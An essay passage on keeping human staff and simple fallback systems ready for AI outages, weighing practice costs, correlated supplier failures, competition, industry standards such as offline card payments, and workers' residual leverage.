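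Practice can also make the service worse. If the AI gets 1% of orders wrong and people get 5% wrong, working by hand on one day in 20 raises the average error rate to 1.2%. That hardly matters for stationery but might be hard to justify for medicines, so a hospital could reasonably use simulated orders instead. More practice on real orders means more errors, but modest amounts may not preserve enough skill. In Park and colleagues' simulations, even a 20% practice rule preserved less than two-fifths of people's original skill.

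Some of this cost is avoidable because a fallback does not have to match the system it replaces. The pharmacy could run a simple program on its own computer that orders a medicine whenever stock falls below a fixed level. The program would order too much of some medicines and miss seasonal changes, but it would need no AI supplier and much less staff time than ordering by hand. Staff would still need to know how to correct it. A second AI supplier might do the job better on an ordinary day, but it could share a data centre with the first, so both could fail at once.

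Competition is a harder problem, because a company that pays for spare staff looks less efficient than its rivals. A common standard can remove this disadvantage. According to Südostschweiz, Mastercard will require all its new cards in Europe to support offline payments from February 2027, and all new terminals from May. Every bank that issues these cards will face the same requirement, so none will lose business to another Mastercard issuer by complying.

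No card network or regulator has that kind of reach over the whole economy. A country that required its companies to keep people able to work without AI would put them at the competitive disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The disadvantage would be smaller if the rule covered only essential services such as hospitals, water and electricity, which mostly serve local customers and cannot easily move abroad.

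Staff kept as a fallback for AI outages cost their employer money while they are idle, but the institution still needs them. They therefore keep some of the leverage that workers would otherwise lose as AI took over the work. That leverage would probably be small, since people whom a hospital needs only during outages can put little pressure on it the rest of the time.
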